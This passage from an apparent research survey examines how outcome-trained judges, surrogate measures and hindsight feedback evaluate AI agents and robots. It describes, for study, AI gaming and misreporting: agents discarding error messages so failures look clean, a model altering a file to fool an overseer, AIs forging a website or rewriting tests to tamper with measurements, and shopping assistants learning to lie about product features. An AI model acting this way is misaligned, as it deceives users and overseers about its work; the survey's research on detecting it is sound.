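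*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (Zbinden, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar classifier for surgical robots handling a needle and tying knots on a practice pad. Trials on the real robot are slow and expensive, so a video model generated footage of what each control program would do. The classifier learned from 2,310 short clips people labelled as showing a success, a physical impossibility (such as a gripper passing through an object) or neither. An attempt counts as a success if a success appears before any impossibility.

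The intraclass correlation was 0.836 between the classifier and the human raters, and 0.811 between two raters. This measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher. The classifier therefore read the videos about as well as another person would have. But the videos were misleading, since some showed a needle snapping into a gripper that had missed it. From these videos, the classifier overestimated the real robot's success rates by 15.3 percentage points on average, and the human raters overestimated them by 14.0 points. Making the classifier agree perfectly with the raters would have removed only 1.3 points of the error.

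In both studies, people assigned the labels by looking at images, without instruments to measure how far the drawer had moved or how firmly the gripper held the needle. The classifiers therefore learned to imitate raters, though on these questions what a rater sees is usually close to what happened.

Images and video can leave out facts that a rater or judge needs. Gao and colleagues note that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain, and that a closed gripper may be holding nothing. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall an early experiment in which people watching video of a simulated robot hand sometimes approved of a grasp when the hand was only in front of the ball. A classifier trained on their labels would make the same mistake. A touch sensor or a second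 camera might have revealed that the hand wasn't holding the ball.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* that software usually reports whether a command worked, but the physical world gives no such signal when a grasp succeeds. Their robots use a prompted model as the judge. It is given the camera images and a description of the intended result, but not the controlling model's account of how the action went. The researchers tested it on 90 moments that two people had labelled after watching the complete attempts. It was right 93.3% of the time, and all six of its errors were false successes, two for failed actions and four for actions still in progress. Such errors are harmful because the robot moves on when it should retry the action or continue it.

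Even an imperfect judge can help a robot complete a multi-step task much more often. A robot that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will complete five steps 33% of the time. According to the researchers' formula, this rises to 91% if a judge with 93% accuracy checks each step and the robot can make up to five attempts at each step. The formula assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt, which may be too optimistic if the robot keeps making the same mistake.

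### A clean log

The robot hand ended up in front of the ball by accident, but training can make such accidents common, because it reinforces whatever earns approval. Lang and colleagues analyse an example in which an agent installs software and a rater reads only the log. The agent can set its command to discard error messages. A successful installation appears in the log either way. If the log doesn't mention the installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent decided not to try or tried, failed and discarded the error.

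Suppose a successful installation is worth 3 to the user, a visible failure −2, a hidden failure −4 (because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong) and no attempt 0. The rater agrees with these values but can't tell whether a clean log means a hidden failure or no attempt. If they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure, they score a clean log at 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4. They score a visible failure at −2, so an agent that has failed gains 1.6 by hiding it.

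Suppose the developer then replaces the rater with an outcome-trained judge that reads the same log. The developer made the labels by inspecting the machines afterwards and recording the true values, and found that 30% of the clean logs hid a failure. The judge therefore scores a clean log at 0.3 × (−4) = −1.2. That is more accurate than the rater's −0.4, but hiding a failure still gets a higher score than reporting it. This changes only if more than 50% of the clean logs in the data hide a failure, which brings the score for a clean log below −2.

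The table shows what this means for an agent whose installations succeed 60% of the time.

| What the agent does | True average value | Rater who suspects 10% | Judge with 30% in its data | Judge with 60% in its data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tries and shows any error | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Tries and hides any error | 0.2 | 1.64 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −2.4 |

The share of hidden failures also changes as the policy learns. A judge trained once will keep scoring clean logs at −1.2 even after the agent has learned to hide every failure. If the developer keeps retraining the judge on new outcomes, the score falls until hiding failures no longer benefits the agent. But once the agent stops hiding them, clean logs no longer conceal failures, and the next round of retraining raises their score. Meanwhile, an agent that was right not to try gets the same low score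 as one that hid a failure.

Lang and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a rater who knows exactly how the agent behaves, and reasons perfectly, could estimate the agent's average value correctly without observing anything. A judge trained on outcomes is in a similar position, but only for the policy that produced its training data.

Showing the judge the agent's commands as well as the log solves the problem more directly. The instruction that discards errors is part of the command, so a judge that reads it can learn to score a hidden failure −4 and no attempt 0. A rater who reads the commands could do the same. Recorded outcomes corrected the rater's guess about how common hidden failures are, but they couldn't help the judge distinguish two cases that looked identical to it.

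### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The general theory has the same structure. Let G(s) be the true return of a run s, and let o(s) be what the rater observes of it. The rater's belief B(s′ | o) is the probability they give to each possible run s′ after observing o. They value the run at the average return under this belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′), summed over all possible runs s′

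Suppose the rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with these averages, and the developer trains a reward model in the ordinary way, as if the rater had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs up to a constant. Training the policy then maximises J_obs, the average of G_obs over the policy's runs, which measures how good the behaviour looks to the rater. But the evaluator wants to maximise J, the average of G.

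The two averages differ because the rater overestimates some runs and underestimates others. Let E⁺ be the average overestimate, counting zero for runs that the rater doesn't overestimate, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate, counted the same way. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing a policy with a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than the reference policy's, so the rater overestimates it more and it looks better. It shows *overjustification* if its E⁻ and J are both lower, so the rater underestimates it less but the evaluator gets less of what they want. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

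Hiding errors from the rater who suspects 10% is deceptive inflation. For an example of overjustification, suppose installations succeed only 20% of the time. Trying and showing any error is now worth 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−2) = −1, so the agent shouldn't try. But a rater who suspects a hidden failure behind 60% of clean logs values the log of an agent that didn't try at −2.4, so the agent looks better if it makes a bad attempt in full view. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

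They prove in Theorem 4.5 that if training in this setting produces a policy that maximises J_obs but isn't truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise J_obs. The theorem assumes that each state of the world always produces the same observation, and relies on the earlier assumptions about how the rater chooses.

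The second policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be higher. That requires a higher E⁺, which together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which together with the lower J is overjustification. The proof doesn't depend on where the score came from, so it also applies to a policy trained on an outcome-trained judge's scores. But the result is too general to show which problem a developer should expect or how serious it will be.

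Lang and colleagues tested the theory on two small simulated installation tasks with an artificial rater. In the task with hidden errors, the agent switched between hiding and showing them at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In the other task, the predictions were right in all but four cases. Lang and Forré cite a more realistic experiment in which a language model altered a file so that a simulated overseer would think a checklist was complete. In another, people with limited time or expertise overestimated the quality of a model's answers and programs.

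### What stays ambiguous

If the developer knows what the rater believes, it seems possible to correct for the rater's mistakes. When a rater approves of the hand in front of the ball, and the developer knows that the rater thinks the hand has grasped it, the approval is evidence that grasping the ball is good. Lang and colleagues tried such a correction in four versions of their simulated tasks. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them. Corrected training found it in three, though the researchers attributed one of those successes to luck.

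The correction can fail because different values can produce the same choices. The rater in the first example values a clean log at −0.4, which fits the true values of 0 for no attempt and −4 for a hidden failure. But it also fits −1 for no attempt and +5 for a hidden failure, since 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4. More comparisons of logs can't settle which is right, even if the developer knows the rater's belief exactly. An AI trained on the second set of values would hide failures on purpose. Lang and colleagues use "ambiguity" for all the changes to the return function that leave the rater's choices unchanged.

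The ambiguity disappears if the rater also judges a few runs in which they know that the agent hid a failure. Their choices then reveal that a hidden failure is worth −4, and the clean log's −0.4 implies that making no attempt is worth 0. More generally, the rater's beliefs have to vary enough between observations to separate everything the rater cares about. Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré prove a version of this condition for beliefs about features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball.

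The developer still has to find out what raters believe. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors about these beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided there is no ambiguity. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of large AI models to stand in for raters' beliefs, but they haven't tested this.

### When the measurement itself is false

In the installation example, the developer could inspect the machine to find out what had happened. An agent with enough control over the machine could falsify that inspection too. Lang and colleagues leave this problem out of their analysis, but they mention an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures the owner that they are growing.

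*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt et al., 2023) studies the case where an AI manipulates several measurements at once to appear to have achieved the desired outcome. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the tests so that they pass. In Camera Dropbox, a simple simulated world, an agent can push a box in front of the camera that monitors it. Showing an outcome-trained judge more of the behaviour doesn't help here. If the judge can see the tampering, it can predict that the measurements will come out well, so it gives a high score, which is correct by the standard of its training data.

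Four datasets test whether a detector can find tampering without access to the truth. One consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector change the contents of a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements then check the vault: how shiny its shiniest object is, how hard its hardest object is, and whether its printed description mentions a diamond. In one program, the robber takes the diamond, but all three measurements are still positive because a rock of equal hardness remains and the protector has rewritten the other two checks to give the expected results.

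The detector is trained on trusted examples, which are simple programs whose measurements are always right, and untrusted examples, whose measurements are sometimes false. It isn't told when they are false. The researchers scored each detector by its AUC at telling cases with the diamond from cases of successful tampering. They used only cases where every measurement is positive, so the detector couldn't use the measurements to tell the two apart.

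One of their methods relies on tampering that only partly works. If the vault's description mentions a diamond but the hardness check fails, something has probably interfered with one of them. The researchers trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations to recognise cases where the measurements disagreed, and used it to look for signs of tampering in cases where all the measurements agreed.

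Four methods beat the simple baselines on the vault programs, but none matched a classifier trained on the true labels. Another dataset contains stories about AIs with a profit target. In some of them, the AI forges a bank's website to fool the auditor. The method based on disagreement did best on this dataset but was far from perfect. A model trained only on the trusted stories did worse than guessing.

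In the most realistic dataset, the methods had to detect whether a function was correct or merely passed its tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first one will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. No method clearly improved on the baselines. The researchers put all these discrepancies into the data themselves, so the results may not carry over to an AI that has learned to tamper during training.

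### Getting a model to report what it knows

To predict the measurements accurately, a model may have to work out whether the diamond is still in the vault. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting the model to report such information truthfully. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the difficulty with two imaginary models. A "direct translator" reports what it internally represents about the world, while a "human simulator" reports what a person would conclude from limited evidence. The two give the same answers wherever people can judge correctly, so a developer can't tell from good results on those cases which one training has produced. Their answers differ where people are mistaken, but the developer has no correct labels for those cases.

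The paper proposes telling the model during training how good the oversight behind each label is. The developer can then ask the model to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This depends on the model extending the pattern beyond the best oversight it has seen, which the developer can't directly check during training.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) describes two other approaches. The first trains a model on questions that are easy to check, in the hope that its accuracy will carry over to hard ones. The baseline that did worse than guessing on the profit stories was a test of this idea, so accuracy doesn't always carry over. The second uses no correct labels and instead searches for true-or-false answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. But a full account of what people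 would believe could also be consistent, so this method might find the human simulator's answers.

### Letting the judge use the software

When the facts can be found, a simpler remedy is to let the judge look for them. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent operated websites and games before a judge assessed them. The agent takes up to 30 actions, such as clicking, typing or pressing keys, and the judge reads the code, the actions and the resulting screenshots. For the calendar patch, an agent could open a date after the autumn clock change and check the hour.

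In the first test, judges predicted which website a user had preferred in each of 6,858 pairs. Gemini 3 Flash was right 65.6% of the time when it saw only the code, 67.6% when it also saw a screenshot and 69.1% when it also had the record of the agent using the site. A trained reward model gained about two points from the same kind of record, but GPT-5.6 Luna gained nothing. The researchers suspect Luna is very good with code but makes poor use of images, so more evidence may help only a judge that can interpret it.

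The second test used 412 requirements for games, such as that the player must be able to stand on platforms. A judge that could only read the code recognised 63.0% of the broken requirements, while the strongest model recognised 71.1% when it could also play the game. Their scores on requirements that worked were similar (91.0% and 92.1%). The paper's headline figures of 77.0% and 81.6% are the averages of each judge's two scores. Playing the game therefore helped mainly with finding faults, though the judge still missed almost three in ten.

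Better feedback also led to better repairs. An agent that could play the game to check its own work fixed 75.5% of the broken requirements within five attempts, compared with 55.4% for an agent that checked only the code. A stronger model decided whether each repair had worked, and the agent that played the game still did better when this model judged the repairs from the code alone.

Chi and colleagues also trained a website-writing model against a reward model that was given only the record of use. Its websites failed to build 11.5% of the time, compared with 18.7% after training against a reward model that was given only code, and its code was 35.7% shorter. Reward models that are given code are known to favour long programs, which may explain the difference in length.

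The labels in all these experiments still came from people. Users chose the better website after trying both for one to ten minutes. For the games, a language model turned users' complaints into requirements, and human annotators checked them. A requirement counted as working if the user confirmed that a fault was fixed or didn't mention it again. The labels therefore miss faults that no user noticed, even if they are clearly visible in the agent's screenshots.

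## What if the outcome arrives long after the verdict is needed?

An agent can open the calendar at a date after the autumn clock change and check the hour, but it can't look up whether the user will still rely on the calendar next year. When a result doesn't exist yet, the developer can wait for it, but waiting makes labels fewer, older and noisier.

Suppose the company behind the coding agent saves 1,000 patches a week and wants to know whether each one still works 26 weeks later. After 30 weeks it has 30,000 patches, but only the 4,000 from the first four weeks have labels. If the company releases a new version of the agent every two months, those 4,000 patches come from a version that is three releases old. A judge fitted to one policy's results can be wrong about another's, as can also happen when judging half-finished mathematics.

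Other causes also have more time to affect the result. The user may buy a new phone, or the project may redesign the calendar. Suppose a better patch raises the share of satisfied users from 50% to 60% after a week, but only from 50% to 51% after a year. The number of records needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of its size, so detecting the difference after a year requires about a hundred times as many records.

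An early verdict, however, can miss most of what matters. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) describes a simulated produce wholesaler where an AI agent does the buying for 90 days. If the agent delivers too little to a restaurant, the restaurant orders less in the following weeks. In 69 of 323 runs with such customers, the model's notes or reasoning linked falling orders to its own short deliveries. The model protected all its customers from further shortfalls within three days in only 12 of those 69 runs. A rater who read the other 57 would have found a sensible diagnosis and might have missed the losses still to come.

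### Predicting the late outcome from early measurements

Medical researchers have long faced this problem. They may want to know whether a cancer treatment prolongs life, but they can measure the size of a tumour much sooner. An early measurement that stands in for a later outcome is called a surrogate. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion for surrogates: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome.

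Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, express the main requirement as a condition on predictions. Let W be the treatment, S the surrogate, Y the late outcome and X what researchers knew about the person beforehand. Then

P(Y | S, X, W) = P(Y | S, X)

The criterion requires that, once researchers know the early measurement S and the person's history X, learning whether the person received the treatment doesn't improve their prediction of the outcome Y. Tumour size fails the criterion if treated patients live longer than untreated patients with the same tumour size and history.

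A surrogate index combines several early measurements, S, into a prediction of a late outcome, Y. Researchers first use older records that contain both S and Y to estimate the average late outcome for each set of early results and baseline characteristics X, μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]. They then run an experiment, measure S, and use μ to fill in the late outcomes they haven't yet observed. The estimated effect is the difference in average μ between the treated and untreated groups.

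For instance, suppose each extra point in mathematics raises a pupil's predicted chance of finishing school by 0.4 percentage points, and each extra point in reading raises it by 0.6. If smaller classes raise the scores by 5 and 3 points, the index predicts a gain of 5 × 0.4 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 percentage points. A surrogate index is in effect an outcome-trained judge that takes early results as input instead of the behaviour itself.

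The method needs an experiment in which the treated and untreated groups differ only by chance or in ways the researchers can adjust for. The early results, or surrogates, must also predict the late outcome the same way in the experiment as in the old records, an assumption Athey and colleagues call comparability. Most importantly, the treatment must affect the late outcome only through the surrogates.

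*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that the criterion can fail even when the whole effect passes through the early measurements, because a hidden cause may influence both those measurements and the final outcome. For example, people with a lot of free time may watch more films this week and also keep their subscription next year, which makes this week's viewing look more valuable than it is.

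Athey and colleagues tested the index on a Californian programme from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In Riverside, a randomised trial showed that the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over nine years. They fitted the index to records from three other places and applied it to Riverside's first six quarters, where it predicted a gain of 6.1 points. Assuming that the average effect over those six quarters would last gave an estimate of 11.7 points.

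But they only knew that six quarters were enough because they had the nine-year results. With one quarter of data, the index predicted a gain of 1.1 points. They also calculated that, without the assumption that the programme worked only through the surrogates, six quarters of data were consistent with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Most of the index's precision therefore came from an assumption that nobody can check until some late outcomes arrive.

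### When satisfaction rises and benefit falls

The assumption is especially doubtful for an AI assistant that can please people without helping them. Suppose that in a company's records, one more point of user satisfaction predicts 0.5 more units of benefit six months later. A new version of its assistant flatters users about their business plans. Satisfaction rises by one point, but some users now put money into plans they would have dropped, which does 0.8 units of harm.

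- Effect predicted by the index: 1 × 0.5 = +0.5
- True effect: 1 × 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3

The harm doesn't pass through satisfaction, so the index omits it and has the wrong sign. Collecting more of the old records would only make the estimate of 0.5 more precise. The true effect could be even worse. Satisfied users may have done well in the past only because good advice caused both their satisfaction and their benefit. In that case, a point of satisfaction gained by flattery might bring no benefit, and the true effect would be −0.8.

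Athey and colleagues give a similar example with advertisements. In records of informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. But a misleading advertisement can attract just as many clicks from people who have no interest in the product. Predicting purchases from both clicks and time spent on the seller's website would probably reduce the error.

The company could likewise add the user's first-month sales to its index. Suppose flattery lowers those sales by two units, and among equally satisfied users, each unit lost predicts 0.3 less later benefit. If the rise in satisfaction still contributes 0.5, the predicted effect of flattery is 0.5 − (2 × 0.3) = −0.1. The prediction still leaves out some of the harm, but the company would now reject the flattering version.

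### Surrogates against long-run results

Online platforms run thousands of randomised experiments a year, which makes it easier to study how often surrogates mislead in practice. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used 200 experiments at Netflix that compared 1,098 variants of its personalisation algorithms with the existing ones. They predicted each variant's average result over 63 days from the same measurement over the first 14 days. The prediction and the full result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

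That figure makes the index look better than it is, because most variants had no clear effect, and always answering "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. (The index found no clear effect in about 86.5% of cases, which would limit agreement to 92.5%, so at least one of the paper's rounded figures must be off.) Agreement is also easier to reach because the 63-day average includes the 14 days used to predict it.

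The results for variants worth launching are more informative. Of the variants that would have been launched based on the index, 79% also had a clear benefit over 63 days, and none was clearly harmful. The index identified 65% of all the variants with a clear benefit over 63 days. The researchers argue that missing about a third of these is acceptable, since shorter experiments let a company test many more variants.

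*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Most participants thought short-run and long-run effects seldom have opposite signs. The exceptions they listed mainly involved changes to content quality or pricing, and aggressive ways of making money from games. For example, Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. Reducing notifications lowered time spent at first but raised it within a year.

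Flattery is more like the exceptions than a typical Netflix experiment, because it makes a reply more appealing without making it more useful. The platforms' good record may therefore be weak evidence about flattery. Harmful changes are also underrepresented in the long-run evidence, because companies usually end experiments early when the results look bad.

Surrogates can also stop predicting the long-term outcome once a company targets them. One participant described how engagement after 7 days might predict engagement after 60, until a team raises the first number by sending everyone a notification every seventh day. Permanent changes cause a further problem because they keep affecting users after the early measurements end. Sigerson and colleagues say chatbots may have a similar problem when a company changes the model or its standing instructions. They conclude that nothing replaces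 a well-run long-term experiment, and that even a few such experiments are valuable for checking a surrogate.

Predicting the late outcome seems better than maximising an early one. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose a business policy and later compared the predictions with 18 months of actual revenue. After the first month, the index's estimates of the policy's effect were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue. A policy chosen to maximise revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably improve on existing practice. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated wholesaler, training an agent to restock each product well raised its daily scores but lowered its profit over 90 days, because delivery fees, ageing stock and limited cash link one day's orders to the next.

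### Rating with hindsight

A surrogate index replaces the late outcome with a prediction from a formula. The developer could instead show raters what would probably happen and let them decide how good that would be. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed this idea for AI assistants that advise shoppers, diners and students, and called it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

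Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and the assistant says the cheapest one has it. The customer is pleased, buys it and gives the assistant a high rating. If the television turns out to lack 8K, a rating given a week later would be much lower. The first rating depends on the customer's prediction, which the assistant has influenced.

Liang and colleagues define the user's utility as the sum of discounted rewards over the N steps after the conversation. Each reward is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is below 1, so later steps count for less. The *foresight value* is the average utility according to the user's beliefs after talking to the assistant. The *hindsight value* is the average utility according to a world model, a separate model of what is true and what will happen next.

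The television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the customer is 95% sure that it has 8K, the foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. If the product data don't give the resolution and a world model estimates a 30% chance of 8K, the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The assistant could raise the foresight value by sounding more certain. As long as the developer keeps the conversation out of the world model's input, sounding more certain can't change the model's estimate, so the assistant can raise the hindsight value only by leading the customer to a better decision.

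The raters must also see far enough ahead. The paper shows that when they compare two policies over N steps, what they haven't seen can change the difference in utility by at most γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, total utility can't exceed 10, and the error is at most 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty.

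### The experiment with simulated customers

In the shopping experiments, an assistant had data on the prices and eight features of three products. The data listed each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer had to ask about the features. The assistants were two small language models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and gave the feedback.

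The simulated customer talked to assistants from two stores, decided what to buy and then chose the store with the better service. In the hindsight condition, it learned whether its purchase met its requirement before making that choice. The researchers collected 10,000 such comparisons for training in each setting. In some experiments they trained the assistant against a reward model fitted to the comparisons, and in others they trained it on the comparisons directly.

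They measured true utility separately. It was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature. Otherwise it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid twice as much as necessary scored 0.5.

When Llama-2-7B was trained against a reward model based on immediate feedback, satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. The assistant had learned to claim that products had features they lacked. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but true utility was higher, at 0.18.

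The researchers then had 200 people test two versions of Llama-3-8B, both trained directly on comparisons. Each person used one version as an assistant for one shopping task, such as finding a television with 8K resolution. They asked about features or prices, decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

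| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants, yet the first assistant's customers would on average have been better off buying nothing. Immediate ratings had a detectable correlation with true utility for the assistant trained on hindsight, but not for the first. Immediate satisfaction was therefore informative about one policy and nearly useless for the other, which is how a surrogate fails when comparability doesn't hold.

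The study is good evidence that people rate differently once they know the outcome, and that training on simulated outcomes can help real people. It is weaker evidence about long delays. Participants learned the result within a five-minute session, spent none of their own money and had a requirement that was either met or not. It is harder to simulate whether a business plan was sound, and harder to reveal the answer in one sentence.

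### A rating that depends on a simulator

A reward model trained on this kind of feedback falls between the two kinds of judge. It still learns from comparisons, but the comparisons contain information about outcomes. The rater decides how much a missing feature or a high price matters, so the developer doesn't have to reduce the aim to one measurement. But the verdict depends on how accurate the simulator is and what it shows the rater.

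In one failed conversation from the paper, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and didn't mention that another, for $770, also had them. The customer bought the $950 model, which had adjustable racks, so the revealed outcome gave no reason for complaint. Learning how a purchase turned out can't reveal a better option that the customer never heard about. The researchers also tried revealing the facts about all three products, which would have exposed the cheaper model.

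The simulator can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues replaced the large world model with the small model they were training, and true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They argue that an assistant has no incentive to distort a simulation that doesn't depend on what it says. But the assistant still influences what the customer buys. If the simulator wrongly assumed that products usually have the features their descriptions leave out, training would favour recommending products with vague descriptions. Using later results as feedback may also invite multi-step reward hacking, which matters most when an AI is trained on those results.

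The simulated customer seems to have been realistic for these tasks. In a separate check with ten scenarios and 30 people in each, it preferred the same store as most of the people every time. Ten scenarios are too few to establish how often it would be wrong.

Later methods use hindsight from real events instead of simulated ones. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026), a "teacher" model re-evaluates an agent's action after seeing its result, and training moves the agent towards the teacher's judgement. *HINT-SD* (2026) applies a similar method to failed attempts at long tasks. In that work, a model's feedback, written after it examined the failure, worked better than the environment's raw output. An error message may show that something went wrong without showing which earlier action to change, so outcomes can be more useful for training once a person or model has interpreted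 them.

### Training on outcomes that arrive late

For some tasks, developers can use past events to get delayed labels without waiting. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-32B to forecast news events such as elections and court decisions. The model received only articles published before a cutoff date and gave a probability for each event. A separate model with access to later articles determined whether the event had happened. The reward was the cross-entropy penalty with its sign reversed.

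The researchers trained the model on 5,120 questions and tested it on 293 later ones from the forecasting site Metaculus. Its average squared error fell from 0.247 to 0.179. Answering 50% every time gives 0.25, so the model had almost no skill before training and moderate skill afterward. A model seven times as large scored 0.211 without this training. Calibration also improved, with the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies falling from 22 to 10 percentage points.

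An election has the same result whatever a model predicts, so past elections remain valid labels for a new version of the model. Most behaviour that a judge has to assess affects the outcome. If a coding agent has only just written a patch, nobody can look in last year's records to find out what would have happened if the agent had submitted it then. Developers can also collect labels for forecasts as events happen. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes a system that stores a model's forecasts with the date when each answer should be known, then retrieves the result and fills in the reward.

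When behaviour does change the outcome, a simulator can provide the missing comparison. Bansal and colleagues restored their simulated wholesaler to its exact state on a morning between day 60 and day 85 of an earlier run, and let an agent based on Qwen3.8-27B continue from there four times. Each continuation had the same history and faced the same chance events as the earlier run, which removes the outside causes that make late outcomes noisy in real life. A continuation received a reward of 1 if it finished the 90 days with more profit than the earlier run, and 0 otherwise.

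On a business it hadn't seen in training, the agent lost an average of $4,495 per 90-day run, compared with $5,984 before training. The difference of $1,489 could easily be due to chance, since its standard error was $1,133. The trained agent did behave more consistently. It withdrew its protection against short deliveries once per run instead of about six times, and only one of its 12 runs lost more than $10,000, compared with three before training.

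Keeping that protection was expensive because the agent held too little stock. It spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, often when it could have ordered from ordinary suppliers in advance. Every training run began on day 60 or later, so the agent never practised the early decisions that determine how much stock and cash a business has by then.

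## What if the recorded outcome is not what the evaluator wanted?

Suppose the company behind the calendar agent gets accurate labels the same day, and has enough of them to train a judge that predicts the label perfectly. The judge can still choose badly, because the label may leave out much of what the company cares about.

Let U be the full value of a behaviour to the evaluator, Y the part that the recorded outcome measures, and Z everything else:

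U = Y + Z

Z is defined as U minus Y, so the equation holds for any label, as long as all three are in the same units. Z is negative when a behaviour does more unrecorded harm than unrecorded good.

For instance, the company might record how many hours a month a patch saves users, but not how many hours of maintenance it adds. Patch A is a small correction that saves 10 hours and adds 1 hour of maintenance, so U is 9. Patch B rewrites the program's date code. It saves 12 hours and adds 8, so U is 4. A judge that predicts Y perfectly scores B at 12 and A at 10, so it picks B, although B's U is 5 hours lower. Choosing by coin toss would give an average U of 6.5 hours, which is better than the judge's 4. More data wouldn't help, since the judge already makes no errors about Y.

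### When ranking by the label still works

The judge ranks two behaviours correctly whenever the gap in Y is larger than any opposing gap in Z. If patch B needed only 2 hours of maintenance, its U would be 10 and the judge would be correct to rank it higher. The ranking would also be correct if both patches needed 8 hours, because a Z that is the same for every candidate doesn't affect their order.

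With many candidates, the important quantity is the slope b, the average change in Z for each extra unit of Y. If the relationship is roughly linear, choosing a behaviour with one more unit of Y changes U by 1 + b on average.

- If b is zero or positive, selection on Y leaves Z alone or raises it.
- If b is between −1 and 0, selection lowers Z, but U still rises.
- If b is below −1, selection lowers U as well.

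Between patches A and B, Z falls by 7 while Y rises by 2, so b is −3.5.

Negative slopes are likely when Y and Z compete for something scarce, such as an agent's time. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) analyses a system that maximises a measure covering only some of the attributes people value. If the system reaches a stable state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there, because any remaining amount could still be traded for more of the measured attributes. A mildly negative slope in a company's old records is therefore only weak reassurance, since people may not have been trying hard to increase Y when those records were made.

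A measure that includes every attribute people value can still rank options wrongly if its weights are wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) gives an example in which people value 2a + b but the measure is a + 2b. An option with a = 3 and b = 1 is worth 7 to people but scores 5, while an option with a = 1 and b = 3 is worth 5 but scores 7. The paper also proves that wrong weights can lead to a disaster only if there is a disastrous option that nobody could improve in one respect without losing something in another.

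### Cost in place of need

The clearest measured case comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments, and they use algorithms to find the patients who need this most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a widely used algorithm of this kind. It uses one year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict what their care will cost the next year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for its programme, and prompted doctors to consider it for others above the 55th percentile.

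The researchers had scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with their later costs, diagnoses and test results, so they didn't have to work around missing outcomes as the bail study did. Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

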